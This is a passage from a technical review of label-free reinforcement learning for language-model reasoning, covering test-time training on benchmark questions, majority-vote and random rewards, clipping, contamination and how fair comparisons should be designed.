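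Counting the labels also changes the comparison, because a competing method could train on them. Wang and colleagues obtained correct answers for 20% of their training samples, which they chose in four different ways. Each time, training on the labelled samples alone worked better than adding majority votes for the rest. Their method, CARE, did benefit from extra votes, but only after a classifier had picked out the most reliable ones. The result may not hold for a hundred labels, which is far fewer than 20% of DAPO-17k, but it makes training on the same labels a necessary comparison. The 20% budget also omits the labels needed to find the best checkpoint, whose evaluation score Wang and colleagues define as their goal.

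Researchers who have no validation set can report the final checkpoint and the whole accuracy curve. The final checkpoint is a fair choice only if they set the length of the run in advance, because stopping when the test score looks good is another way of choosing the best checkpoint. The curve shows how much the result depends on when the run stops. If accuracy stays within a point or two from step 100 to step 300, almost any stopping rule would do. If it peaks at step 60 and then drops by 20 points, the peak shows what someone with the answers could have achieved, and the label-free result to report is the score at the planned stopping point.

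## What does a score mean after training on the test questions?

A team can train on the test questions without using the answer key for any decision. In the headline experiment of Zuo and colleagues, the model trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without their answers, and was then tested on the same questions. This is test-time training, which means updating a model's weights on the questions it will be scored on. An ordinary benchmark score estimates how well a model would answer new questions of the same kind. A score after test-time training is weak evidence of how well it would do so, unless other evidence shows that the gain carries over to new questions.

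### The test-time RL experiment

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark. Voting over 64 responses makes the result steadier, and using only 32 of them for the weight update saves computation. The table shows the main results as average accuracy over 16 responses per question, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
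| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

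Scores rose in 23 of the 24 runs. The mathematics gains range from 5 to 40 points, while the changes on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond range from −1.4 to +4.9. GPQA questions have four options, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B started only 4 points above the 25% expected from guessing. The majority answer from such a model is often wrong, and many responses share the wrong answer because there are so few options. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score fell by 1.4 points, about 1.2 standard errors of response sampling, so training probably had little effect.

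Six more models, tested only on the mathematics benchmarks, improved in 17 of 18 runs. The exception was Mistral-Nemo on AIME 2024, where its score fell from 0.8% to zero. Its MATH-500 score rose from 40.8% to 51.0%.

An independent rerun reproduced the gain on the training questions, at least in mathematics. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five instruction-tuned models, again training on the test questions. They fixed the amount of training for each benchmark in advance and reported the final checkpoint. Of 20 runs on mathematics competitions and MATH-500, 18 raised the score and two collapsed. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, the score rose from 40.3% to 57.4%, close to the rise from 43.9% to 61.6% that Zuo and colleagues had reported. Of ten runs on multiple-choice benchmarks,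 five raised the score, four lowered it and one collapsed.

The AIME scores also suggest how far training had gone. With 16 responses to each of 30 questions, only about one possible score in 16 corresponds to a whole number of questions. None of the 12 starting scores does, but seven of the 12 trained scores do. For example, 46.7% is 14 questions, 23.3% is seven and 10.0% is three. We would expect this if the trained model answered each question either always correctly or always wrongly. In that case, 16 responses contain hardly more information than one, and the score is the share of questions that the model always answers correctly.

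### Two claims and the comparisons they need

"The model now answers these questions better" and "the model would answer new questions better" are different claims, and they need different comparisons.

| Comparison | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Starting and trained model, on the training questions | whether the model answers these questions better |
| Trained model and starting model with equal compute, on the training questions | whether training is a better use of compute than more sampling |
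| Training with votes and training with correct answers, on the same questions | how much the missing answers cost |
| Starting and trained model, on questions absent from training | whether the gain carries over |

The main results of Zuo and colleagues belong in the first row. They also ran the comparison in the third row, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the correct answers, a run they call "RL (leakage)" and treat as an upper bound. Majority-vote training scored nearly as high, which shows that the votes were almost as useful as the correct answers for training on these questions. But both models trained on the test questions, so we can't tell from the comparison how either would do on new ones. MATH-500 is also a favourable case, because this model's votes are right far more often there than on AIME 2024, where its first votes were right on only 37% of the questions.

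Another table in the study mixes the two kinds of score. It lists the trained model beside models that had learned from thousands of labelled problems, all scored with greedy decoding. The test-time version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 43.3% on AIME 2024, the same as Oat-Zero-7B, which used 8,900 labelled problems. Zuo and colleagues nevertheless describe their result as surpassing every model trained on large datasets, though they concede that the different set-ups make the comparison "seem unfair". One method had the test questions, and the others had correct answers to their training problems, so a tie or a win is weak evidence of which is the better way to train.

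### Is training on unlabelled test questions legitimate?

Whether training on the test questions is legitimate depends on what the user needs. A team might have 500 unsolved problems, want only the correct answers to them, and never use the model again. The training requires only the questions, which the team already has, and the relevant score is how many of the 500 the model gets right. Statisticians call this transductive prediction, where the cases are known in advance and only their labels are missing.

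In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) defend this kind of specialisation. They argue that a model trained for known target tasks has to generalise only to those tasks, so they drop GRPO's KL penalty. Their own method is more cautious than training on the test questions. It uses those questions to select about 1,000 related problems from a corpus of 265,000 with checkable answers, after removing overlaps with the tests, and trains on the selected problems. With this method, Qwen3-8B rose from 21.7% to 50.8% on AIME 2024 and from 23.3% to 41.7% on AIME 2025. Training on 1,000 randomly chosen problems gave 41.7% and 38.3%, so most of the gain didn't depend on knowing the test questions. These figures are probably a little high, because they are the highest smoothed scores from each run.

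The argument against listing test-time scores beside ordinary ones is that most readers use a benchmark to predict how a model will perform on new questions. A model's score on the 30 AIME questions is a poor estimate of that if the model has practised on them dozens of times, even if it never saw an answer. The other models in the table could also have practised on these questions, but their developers deliberately excluded them from training.

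Training on the test questions is also impractical for someone who asks a chatbot one question, because they don't have a whole benchmark of similar questions and several hours to spare. In an appendix, Zuo and colleagues define test-time training as adapting to each test sample at inference time, but their experiment required the whole benchmark in advance. They list training on a stream of arriving questions as future work.

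For a fixed batch of questions, a test-time score is a fair measure if the competing methods get the same questions and compute. It is not comparable to held-out scores and does not belong in the same column, even if it is marked "no labelled data".

### How much compute would the untrained model need?

Zuo and colleagues give the length of training in episodes, a term they don't define. If an episode is one pass through the questions, the number of responses generated for AIME is:

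80 passes × 30 questions × 64 responses = 153,600 responses, or 5,120 per question

The corresponding figures are 1,920 responses per question for AMC and 640 for MATH-500. With a limit of 3,072 tokens per response, the AIME run could have generated up to 472 million tokens.

The run generated responses and used half of them for weight updates. By a common rule of thumb, training on a token takes about three times as many arithmetic operations as generating it, so the whole run took about 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 times as many operations as the generation alone. With the same number of operations, the untrained model could have written about 12,800 responses to each question. The real figure depends on the hardware, because generation usually runs less efficiently than training.

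The study reports that the trained model scores higher than a vote over 64 responses from the starting model, but training used 80 times as many responses. *Best-of-∞* (2025) studies majority voting with at least 80 responses per problem, which it describes as significantly more test-time computation than in earlier work.

Extra votes may not help much, though. Wang and colleagues, in their analysis of vote reliability, separate two reasons for a wrong vote. With few responses, a less common answer can win by luck, and sampling more responses reduces this risk. But if the model's most probable answer is wrong, more responses only make the wrong result more certain. For a question with two possible answers, let ρ be the chance that one response is correct and m the number of responses. If ρ is below 0.5, then:

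chance of a wrong vote ≥ 1 − exp(−2m(0.5 − ρ)²)

With ρ = 0.4, the vote is wrong at least 72% of the time with 64 responses and almost always with 5,120. The accuracy of majority voting therefore levels off at the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. If the starting model has reached that level by 64 responses, thousands more won't bring it up to the trained model's score, and training has achieved something that voting alone could not.

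*Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) made this type of comparison by using its method's training compute for additional votes. Even with 1.5 times the compute, a vote over 18 responses scored 12.8 points lower than the trained model with eight responses, and adding votes barely changed the score (22.7%, 22.2% and 22.6%). The score is called "minority accuracy". If it covers questions on which correct answers are in the minority, as the name suggests, it puts voting at a disadvantage, so the gap over all questions could be smaller.

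An equal-compute comparison should also let the untrained model use the unlabelled questions in other ways. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (Parascandolo, Sangineto and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the vote for response length, because longer responses tend to be wrong more often. The method uses only unlabelled test questions and leaves the weights unchanged, and the paper reports consistent improvements over plain voting. A fair test would give the starting model the same questions, the same total compute, a well-chosen prompt and the best voting rule that needs no answers. Both models would then submit one final answer per question, using voting if it helps.

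Training can save computation if the model goes on to answer many new questions. Training happens once, and afterwards the model needs only one response per question, whereas the untrained model needs several responses to take a vote each time. This argument for training depends on how well the model answers new questions, which scores on the 30 training questions can't establish.

### Does the gain carry over to other questions?

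Zuo and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark and scoring it on others. Scores rose substantially on all of them, and they conclude that the method does not rely on overfitting. The result makes it unlikely that the model merely memorised answers to its training questions, since those would be useless on another test. The evidence is otherwise thin, because it comes from one starting model and from greedy decoding. That model also lost 21.6 points on MATH-500 because of a chat template. If training on one benchmark teaches it to cope with the prompt, its scores will rise on every benchmark that uses the same prompt.

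He et al. tested transfer by training another model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with majority votes on the 40 questions of AMC 2023. Its scores rose and then held steady both on those questions and on AIME 2024. When trained on about 17,000 problems instead, the same model improved and then declined.

To test whether the number of problems determines whether training collapses, He and colleagues trained on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, with 600 updates per run. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more broke down. When they repeated the 32- and 512-problem runs with three random seeds each, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed and all of the runs with 512 did. Longer training cannot explain the difference, because every run had the same number of updates. They suggest that training on a small set changes the model locally and leaves the rest of its behaviour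 intact. After training, the KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove it.

He and colleagues conclude that test-time training is a safe use of label-free rewards. The rerun by Wang and colleagues is a reason for caution, because Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct both collapsed on AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. They had started at 0.8% and 0.3% accuracy. Using a small set evidently doesn't prevent collapse when a model gets almost every question wrong at the start.

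### Training on wrong answers

The most puzzling transfer result comes from a training set deliberately chosen for its wrong majority votes. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each problem in their large collection and trained on 32 problems where the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. In a few early steps, the most common answer was right on one or two problems. After step 100, it was wrong on every problem and the model's responses increasingly agreed with one another, yet the model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

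The model seems unlikely to have learned correct solutions from this. Each wrong vote makes the correct answer rarer, and once it has disappeared from the samples, the rewards can't bring it back. Something other than practice at solving these 32 problems correctly must have improved the scores on the other benchmarks.

Zuo and colleagues call their explanation for learning from wrong votes a "lucky hit". When a wrong answer wins the vote, the other wrong answers still get a reward of 0, just as they would with the answer key. On AIME 2024, the base model's responses were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of them. As a result, 92% of the rewards were correct even though only 37% of the votes were. This explanation works less well for the 32 problems, because He and colleagues chose them for having a popular wrong answer. If over 40% of the responses give that answer,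 then over 40% of the rewards are wrong from the start, and the share grows as the model converges.

Two other explanations remain. The vote favours responses that finish and state a readable answer, whichever answer wins, so training may teach a base model to do this on any benchmark. Training may also make the model give its preferred answers more consistently in general, which raises the score wherever those answers are right. He et al. favour the second explanation. Counting the responses with a readable answer before and after training would help to separate the two.

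Their single-problem experiments have the same ambiguity. They trained the model with a confidence reward on one MATH-500 problem at a time, choosing six problems on which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong. The model then solved two other problems that it had initially got wrong. However, training directly on either of those two had also corrected the model's answer, so they were unusually easy to improve and do not show how often such transfer happens.

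If training on wrong answers can raise scores on other benchmarks, then a rise on other benchmarks, including the one Zuo and colleagues report, is not enough to show that a model has learned to solve problems. Transfer shows that the change is general, but it could be that the model presents its answers better.

### Does seeing the test questions matter at all?

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured the effect of exposure to test questions more directly, though with correct answers as the reward. Using benchmarks with separate training and test questions, they trained one copy of a model on the training questions and another on the test questions, then evaluated both on the test questions. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged over ten evaluation runs.

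| Benchmark | Starting model | RL on training questions | RL on test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DeepScaleR problems | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 |

Chen and colleagues express the gap as a share of the test-trained model's score. For GSM8K, the gap is (91.87 − 91.72) / 91.87, or 0.16%. The largest gap for either model size was 1.07%. They found similarly small gaps with a Llama model and with DAPO instead of GRPO.

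Supervised fine-tuning gave a different result. On MATH, the same model scored 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test questions and 42.0% after fine-tuning on worked solutions to the training questions. Both scores are below the starting model's 68.8%, but fine-tuning on the test questions lowered the score much less. Models seem to learn far less from individual questions through RL than through supervised fine-tuning.

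Chen and colleagues see the lack of a gap as a flaw in the benchmarks, which they think no longer distinguish generalisation from pattern matching. A simpler reading is that a short RL run mainly changes general habits, which a model can learn from any similar set of questions. On MATH, training on a tenth of the training questions was enough to reach 73.6%. If so, the model Zuo and colleagues trained might have scored nearly as high on MATH-500 after training on other problems from the same collection.

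Extending this to AIME would be risky. Chen and colleagues trained for five passes, while Zuo and colleagues appear to have made 80 passes over 30 questions, which gives the model many more chances to settle on an answer to each one. The labelled experiments also used instruction-tuned models, and the gains on three of the four benchmarks were under 7 points, so there was little gain that exposure to the test questions could explain.

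How well a gain carries over also depends on how similar the new questions are to the training questions. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on 2,000 closely related problems and tested on five groups of 80, each further in meaning from the training problems than the last. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points on the nearest group and lost 2.5 on the farthest. The 3-billion-parameter model went from a gain of 2.3 to a loss of 3.8. A loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems, but the decline across the groups is steady in both models.

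### Splitting the benchmark and swapping the halves

Researchers can measure the effect of exposure for a label-free method with a single benchmark:

1. Divide the questions at random into two halves, A and B, keeping near-identical questions in the same half.
2. Train one copy of the starting model on A, without answers, and score it on both halves.
3. Train a fresh copy on B with the same settings and the same number of updates, and score it on both halves.

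Here is an invented example for a benchmark of 500 questions.

| Model | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50 | 54 |
| Trained on A | 72 | 68 |
| Trained on B | 65 | 75 |

The two copies gained 22 and 21 points (average 21.5) on the questions they trained on, and 14 and 15 points (average 14.5) on the questions they had not seen. About two-thirds of the gain therefore carries over to new questions from the same source, and the other 7 points depend on having trained on the question itself.

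The swap is needed because the two halves differ in difficulty. Comparing only the first copy's scores, 72% and 68%, would give an exposure effect of 4 points, but that gap also reflects B being easier. With both copies, every question has one score from a model that trained on it and one from a model that did not, so the comparison is paired. Repeating the procedure with new splits and training seeds would show how much the result varies between runs.

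The average accuracy on the unseen halves, 66.5% in the example, is the figure comparable to ordinary held-out scores. It may slightly understate the method's performance because each copy trained on only half the questions. A third run on the full benchmark would show whether training on half the questions improves accuracy on seen questions about as much as training on all of them.

One year of AIME has 30 questions, which is too few for this control. If the paired differences have a variance of 0.1, the power formula gives a smallest detectable effect of about 16 points with 30 questions and 4 points with 500. Pooling ten years of AIME would provide 300 questions and lower the smallest detectable effect to about 5 points.

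## Would an uninformative reward, or a memorised benchmark, give the same gain?

If training on wrong answers can raise a model's scores on other benchmarks, the content of the reward may matter less than the training itself. Medical researchers handle a similar problem with a placebo, because some patients recover for reasons unrelated to the drug. Label-free RL can use a spurious reward, which has little, no or negative relation to correctness. The simplest is a coin toss for each response. The model trains on the same questions, with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps, as a model rewarded by majority vote. If it improves as much, the votes have added nothing measurable.

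The choice of benchmark can also mislead. Benchmark questions circulate on the web, often with solutions, and a model already trained on them may recall a solution instead of working one out. Researchers call this contamination. RL could then raise the score by making recall more reliable, which wouldn't help with new questions.

### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps on a large set of problems separate from the test questions, changing only the reward between runs. For the majority-vote reward, they had the starting model answer each training question 64 times and used its most common answer as a fixed label throughout training. For the incorrect-answer reward, they kept only the questions whose label was wrong and rewarded responses that matched it. The table gives the gains on MATH-500 in percentage points.

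| Reward | Gain | Difference from random |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +7.7 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | +5.7 |
| Incorrect answer | +24.1 | +2.7 |
| Random (coin toss) | +21.4 | 0 |
| Answer format only | +13.8 | −7.6 |

A coin toss produced 79% of the majority-vote gain, measured from the starting score of 49.4% that Chandak and colleagues dispute.

Majority voting beat the random reward by 5.7 points (5.1 in an earlier draft). Sampling noise in the scores probably doesn't explain all of that difference. Sampling one response per question gives the difference a standard error of at most 2.8 points, and the researchers also smoothed the scores over ten training steps.

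Variation between training runs is a bigger concern. Shao and colleagues repeated the random-reward experiment with other coin probabilities, including one that rewarded one response in a thousand. All of these runs eventually improved by 15 to 20 points, compared with 21.4 in the main run. If equally uninformative rewards give results several points apart, one run per reward isn't enough to show reliably that votes are better than coin tosses.

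Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the model had learned from correct votes, because a majority vote, unlike a coin toss, favours responses with a readable answer. The incorrect-answer reward also favours readable answers, and it came within 3.0 points of the majority vote. But this reward is still partly informative. Shao and colleagues point out that many incorrect labels are close to the right value, so a response with mostly sound reasoning can earn the reward.

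The 5.7-point difference between majority votes and the coin toss shows how much the choice of reward mattered in this experiment. Correct answers beat the coin toss by 7.7 points, so majority votes achieved about three-quarters of that advantage without an answer key. But 5.7 points is not the "genuine" part of the majority-vote gain. Subtraction would give that only if the effects of training and of the votes added up, and they may overlap because both rewards can bring out the same habits.

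### Other model families

The same rewards had very different effects on other models. Shao and colleagues trained eight more, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and OLMo2 families. The two OLMo2 models, whose training data is public, improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers and changed little with spurious rewards. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except the random one.

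Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is the most encouraging case for label-free RL. Its AIME score rose when rewards were based on correct answers or majority votes, but not with format, incorrect or random rewards. This is much better evidence that the votes contain useful information than a gain that also appears with those placebo rewards. The gains were noisy, though, and smaller than those of the Qwen models.

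Shao and colleagues also ran Zuo and colleagues' test-time method on ten models. It consistently improved the Qwen models but, with few exceptions, not the others. This seems to conflict with the original study, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also improved substantially on MATH-500. The difference may be because Shao and colleagues kept the original settings and didn't tune them for each new model. Still, a method that has worked only on Qwen models may depend on something particular to them.

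### How a coin toss could favour likely behaviour

Random rewards should cancel out. Each token is as likely to belong to a rewarded response as to an unrewarded one, so the pushes up and down should average zero. Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping term prevents this, in the following way:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each of 64 questions, and a coin decides each reward. The advantages average zero and have no connection with the content of the responses.
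2. The trainer splits these 1,024 responses into eight updates. After the first update, token probabilities have already moved, and some have left the clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2 times their original value.
3. Suppose that a token has drifted above the band. Clipping then cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so on average the token moves back down. Below the band, the reverse applies, and the token moves back up.
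4. A token with probability 0.85 can never rise above its band, because 1.2 × 0.85 is 1.02 and no probability exceeds 1. It therefore never meets the downward correction, but it does get the upward one if it falls below 0.68. A token with probability 0.02 meets the downward correction as soon as it passes 0.024.

For a token whose probability is r times its original value, the average push is:

push towards higher r = +μ if r < 0.8, 0 if 0.8 ≤ r ≤ 1.2, and −μ if r > 1.2

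Here μ is half the average size of an advantage, or about 0.48 for 16 responses. The downward correction does not apply to tokens with a probability above 0.83. Training on random rewards should therefore make likely tokens more likely and keep rare ones rare. In the experiments, the average probability of the model's tokens rose with clipping and stayed about level without it.

### Why likely behaviour helped Qwen

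Making a model's usual behaviour more common helps only if that behaviour tends to produce right answers. Shao and colleagues' example is code-style reasoning. Before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and made up the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.) Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%.

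That change alone could account for about half of the gain. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, the new mix of responses would score 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, a rise of 10 points. The remaining 11 points must come from something else, such as higher accuracy in the responses with code. Less repetition may also have contributed, because Shao and colleagues found that a reward for avoiding obvious repetition also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models, and responses with code were often free of repetition.

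Code doesn't help every model. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92% of its responses, but was right 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without it. Nearly all of its gain came from questions where it switched from code to ordinary language. The Python prompt that helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by about 20 points.

To test whether code causes the gains, the researchers withheld the reward from any response containing Python. The format reward then stopped improving Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-answer reward worked less well on AMC and AIME but as well as before on MATH-500, so code can't be the only habit involved. Training with correct answers also went differently, with code becoming more common at first and then rarer, while the accuracy of responses in ordinary language rose.

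### Is clipping really responsible?

The direct test is to repeat the random-reward training without clipping. Shao and colleagues did this in two ways, by switching clipping off in the program and by making only one update per batch. Neither gave a reliable improvement. But the one-update runs made only one-eighth as many updates, which could explain why they didn't improve. The runs with clipping switched off varied widely between seeds, and some reached high accuracy. Even so, in their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make clipping the main explanation and say that gains from random rewards do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

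In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same model, training data and main settings, and got nearly the opposite result. Accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The two groups used different training software and may have used different prompts, so it isn't clear which result is more general.

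Chen and colleagues also calculate that the unclipped training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, but this argument is weaker than their experiment. With random rewards, the unclipped signal changes direction from one update to the next and largely cancels, while the correction could keep pushing the same way. The total from random pushes grows with the square root of the number of updates, while the total from steady pushes grows linearly. A steady correction one-seventeenth as large would therefore catch up after about 17² = 289 updates, and 300 training steps contain 2,400. The correction may be smaller or less steady than this, but the ratio alone doesn't show that its effect is negligible.

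Their own explanation is that random rewards do less harm to strong models. Suppose 12 of 16 responses are right. Correct rewards would give the right responses a combined reward of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3 above the group's average. Random rewards would give them 0 on average, a loss of 3. If only eight were right, the loss would be 4. This could explain why training is steadier for stronger models, but not why they improve, because random rewards don't favour right responses on average in either case.

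Chen and colleagues used random rewards to train a Llama model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping, so gains from random rewards aren't confined to Qwen models. But the starting score looks too low, because the same model scored 51.7% on the much harder AIME 2024 when Zuo and colleagues allowed it longer responses. Training may have taught it to finish within the 8,192-token limit.

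According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell and colleagues (2025) doubt that random rewards have a consistent effect. In their experiments, random rewards didn't reliably improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. They attribute the reported gains to details of the training algorithms and to flawed evaluation. Their explanation fits the variation between seeds and the disputed starting score, although Shao and colleagues repeatedly saw gains with clipping.

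*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) goes further by removing the mathematics from the training questions. It trains a checkpoint of OLMo-2 with random rewards on sequences of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. After 500 steps, the two versions reached very different accuracies. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. Since neither the questions nor the rewards contained any mathematics, the instruction must have caused the difference. The paper proposes that a prompt can bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and rewards, so the outcome also depends on the starting model.

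### Had the model already seen the benchmark?

Wu and colleagues suspected that the Qwen models had been trained on the test questions. They gave each model the beginning of a question and let it continue. A model is unlikely to reproduce a long ending word for word unless it was trained on the question. The table shows how often the models completed the question exactly when given the first 60%.

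| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. The contrast with AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, which both appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, is strong evidence of contamination. However, it matters where the questions are cut off. Given the first 80% of each question, all three models completed 10% to 17% of AIME 2025 questions exactly, probably because the endings of competition problems are short and predictable.

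A model can have seen a benchmark question without memorising its answer. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when they change the numbers in familiar benchmark questions, which a model that only recalled answers could not do. It may have learned the method from worked solutions to those questions, which would still make it more accurate on them than on new problems.

Contamination also probably doesn't explain every label-free gain. Li, Skripkin and colleagues reported a large gain on Minerva Math from confidence training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of only one of the benchmark's 272 questions, so that gain probably didn't come from recalling leaked questions.

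### A newly generated arithmetic test

To eliminate contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, in 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with 5-step problems and once with 10-step ones.

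Many answers have long decimals, so a model would almost never match one exactly. The researchers therefore replaced the usual reward of 0 or 1 with a graded one. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, and with a tiny constant ε to avoid division by zero:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

One 5-step problem has the answer 8586.000365. An answer of 8586 earns almost the full reward, 8586.5 earns about 0.75, and a rough estimate of 8500 earns about 0.49. A higher score may therefore partly reflect better approximation.

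For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the rewards had these effects:

| Reward during training | Result on new arithmetic problems |
|---|---|
| Correct (graded) | steady improvement, beyond the best of 16 attempts by the starting model |
| Random | unstable, with no reliable improvement |
| Incorrect majority answer | little change, or small and unstable gains |
| Inverted (right answers get 0) | rapid collapse |

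The small gains from spurious rewards faded when the problems grew from 5 to 10 steps. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to learning the answer format. They conclude that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, is the main reason random rewards work on MATH-500.

The experiment shows that spurious rewards don't help on every mathematical task. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the arithmetic problems differ from MATH-500 in other ways besides being new. They require long calculations without a calculator, and they are hard mainly because they demand precision. Even with the correct reward, the model didn't learn to do them perfectly. A random reward might fail on them because the model has no good methods for such problems. The main experiments also omit an ordinary majority-vote reward, so they don't show whether label-free training would have worked.

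Wu and colleagues also measured the word overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between each model's responses before and after RL. After random-reward training, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the arithmetic problems. They take the high overlap as evidence that the model retrieves the same memorised text. But two calculations full of different decimals will overlap less than two explanations in ordinary words. Comparing pairs of responses from the model before RL on each benchmark would show how much of the difference already existed.

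### Unseen tasks that the model is good at

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that what matters is how well a model can already do the task, whether or not it has seen the questions. They measure this ability with the starting model's pass@k. Their best test cases come from KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning tasks designed to depend little on prior knowledge. On its Operation and Counterfactual categories, both of their models had high pass@k, and neither could complete a shortened question. The table shows accuracy before training and after training with each of four rewards. "Low entropy" means training the model to be more certain of its responses.

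| Model and task | Before | Correct | Random | Majority vote | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 69.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 56.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Counterfactual | 17.2 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Logic | 8.0 | 46.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
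| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 67.2 | 73.6 |

On Operation, a random reward nearly doubled the score of Qwen2.5-7B, with no sign that the questions had leaked. Such gains therefore don't require contamination, unless the model had seen similar questions that the completion test missed. The format reward raised the Operation score by 10.0 points, so better formatting may explain some of the 26.4-point gain from the random reward. On Logic, where the starting model was weak, only rewarding correct answers helped.

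A model's prior strength on a task doesn't fully predict how these rewards will affect its score. *Mirage or Method?* lists Counterfactual as a task Qwen2.5-7B is good at, yet majority voting slightly lowered the score there, while the random reward raised it by 13.6 points. Results for random rewards also differ between laboratories. In *Mirage or Method?*, a coin-toss reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points, but in Shao and colleagues' experiments it was the only reward that didn't clearly improve this model.

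The table also contains some of the best evidence for label-free rewards. On MATH-500, majority voting beat the random reward by 11.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 10.9 points for Llama. With one response to each of the 500 questions, the Llama difference is about 3.6 standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. Because the random reward made Llama worse, Llama's gain from majority voting can't be explained by an effect of training in general. Low-entropy training also beat the random reward on MATH-500, by 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11.5 points for Llama.

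On Operation, majority voting had almost no advantage over the coin toss: it was 2.8 points ahead for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.0 behind for Llama. The scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions, so neither difference is larger than chance could easily produce. Reporting only Qwen2.5-7B's rise from 27.2% to 56.4% with majority voting would have made the voting look very effective.

### Where the explanations disagree

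Clipping, contamination and prior strength can overlap as explanations. In Wu and colleagues' account, contamination makes the right answer likely, and clipping then makes likely answers more likely. Contamination can also contribute to prior strength, since a model may be good at a benchmark partly because its questions leaked. The explanations differ most in their predictions for a random reward under particular conditions.

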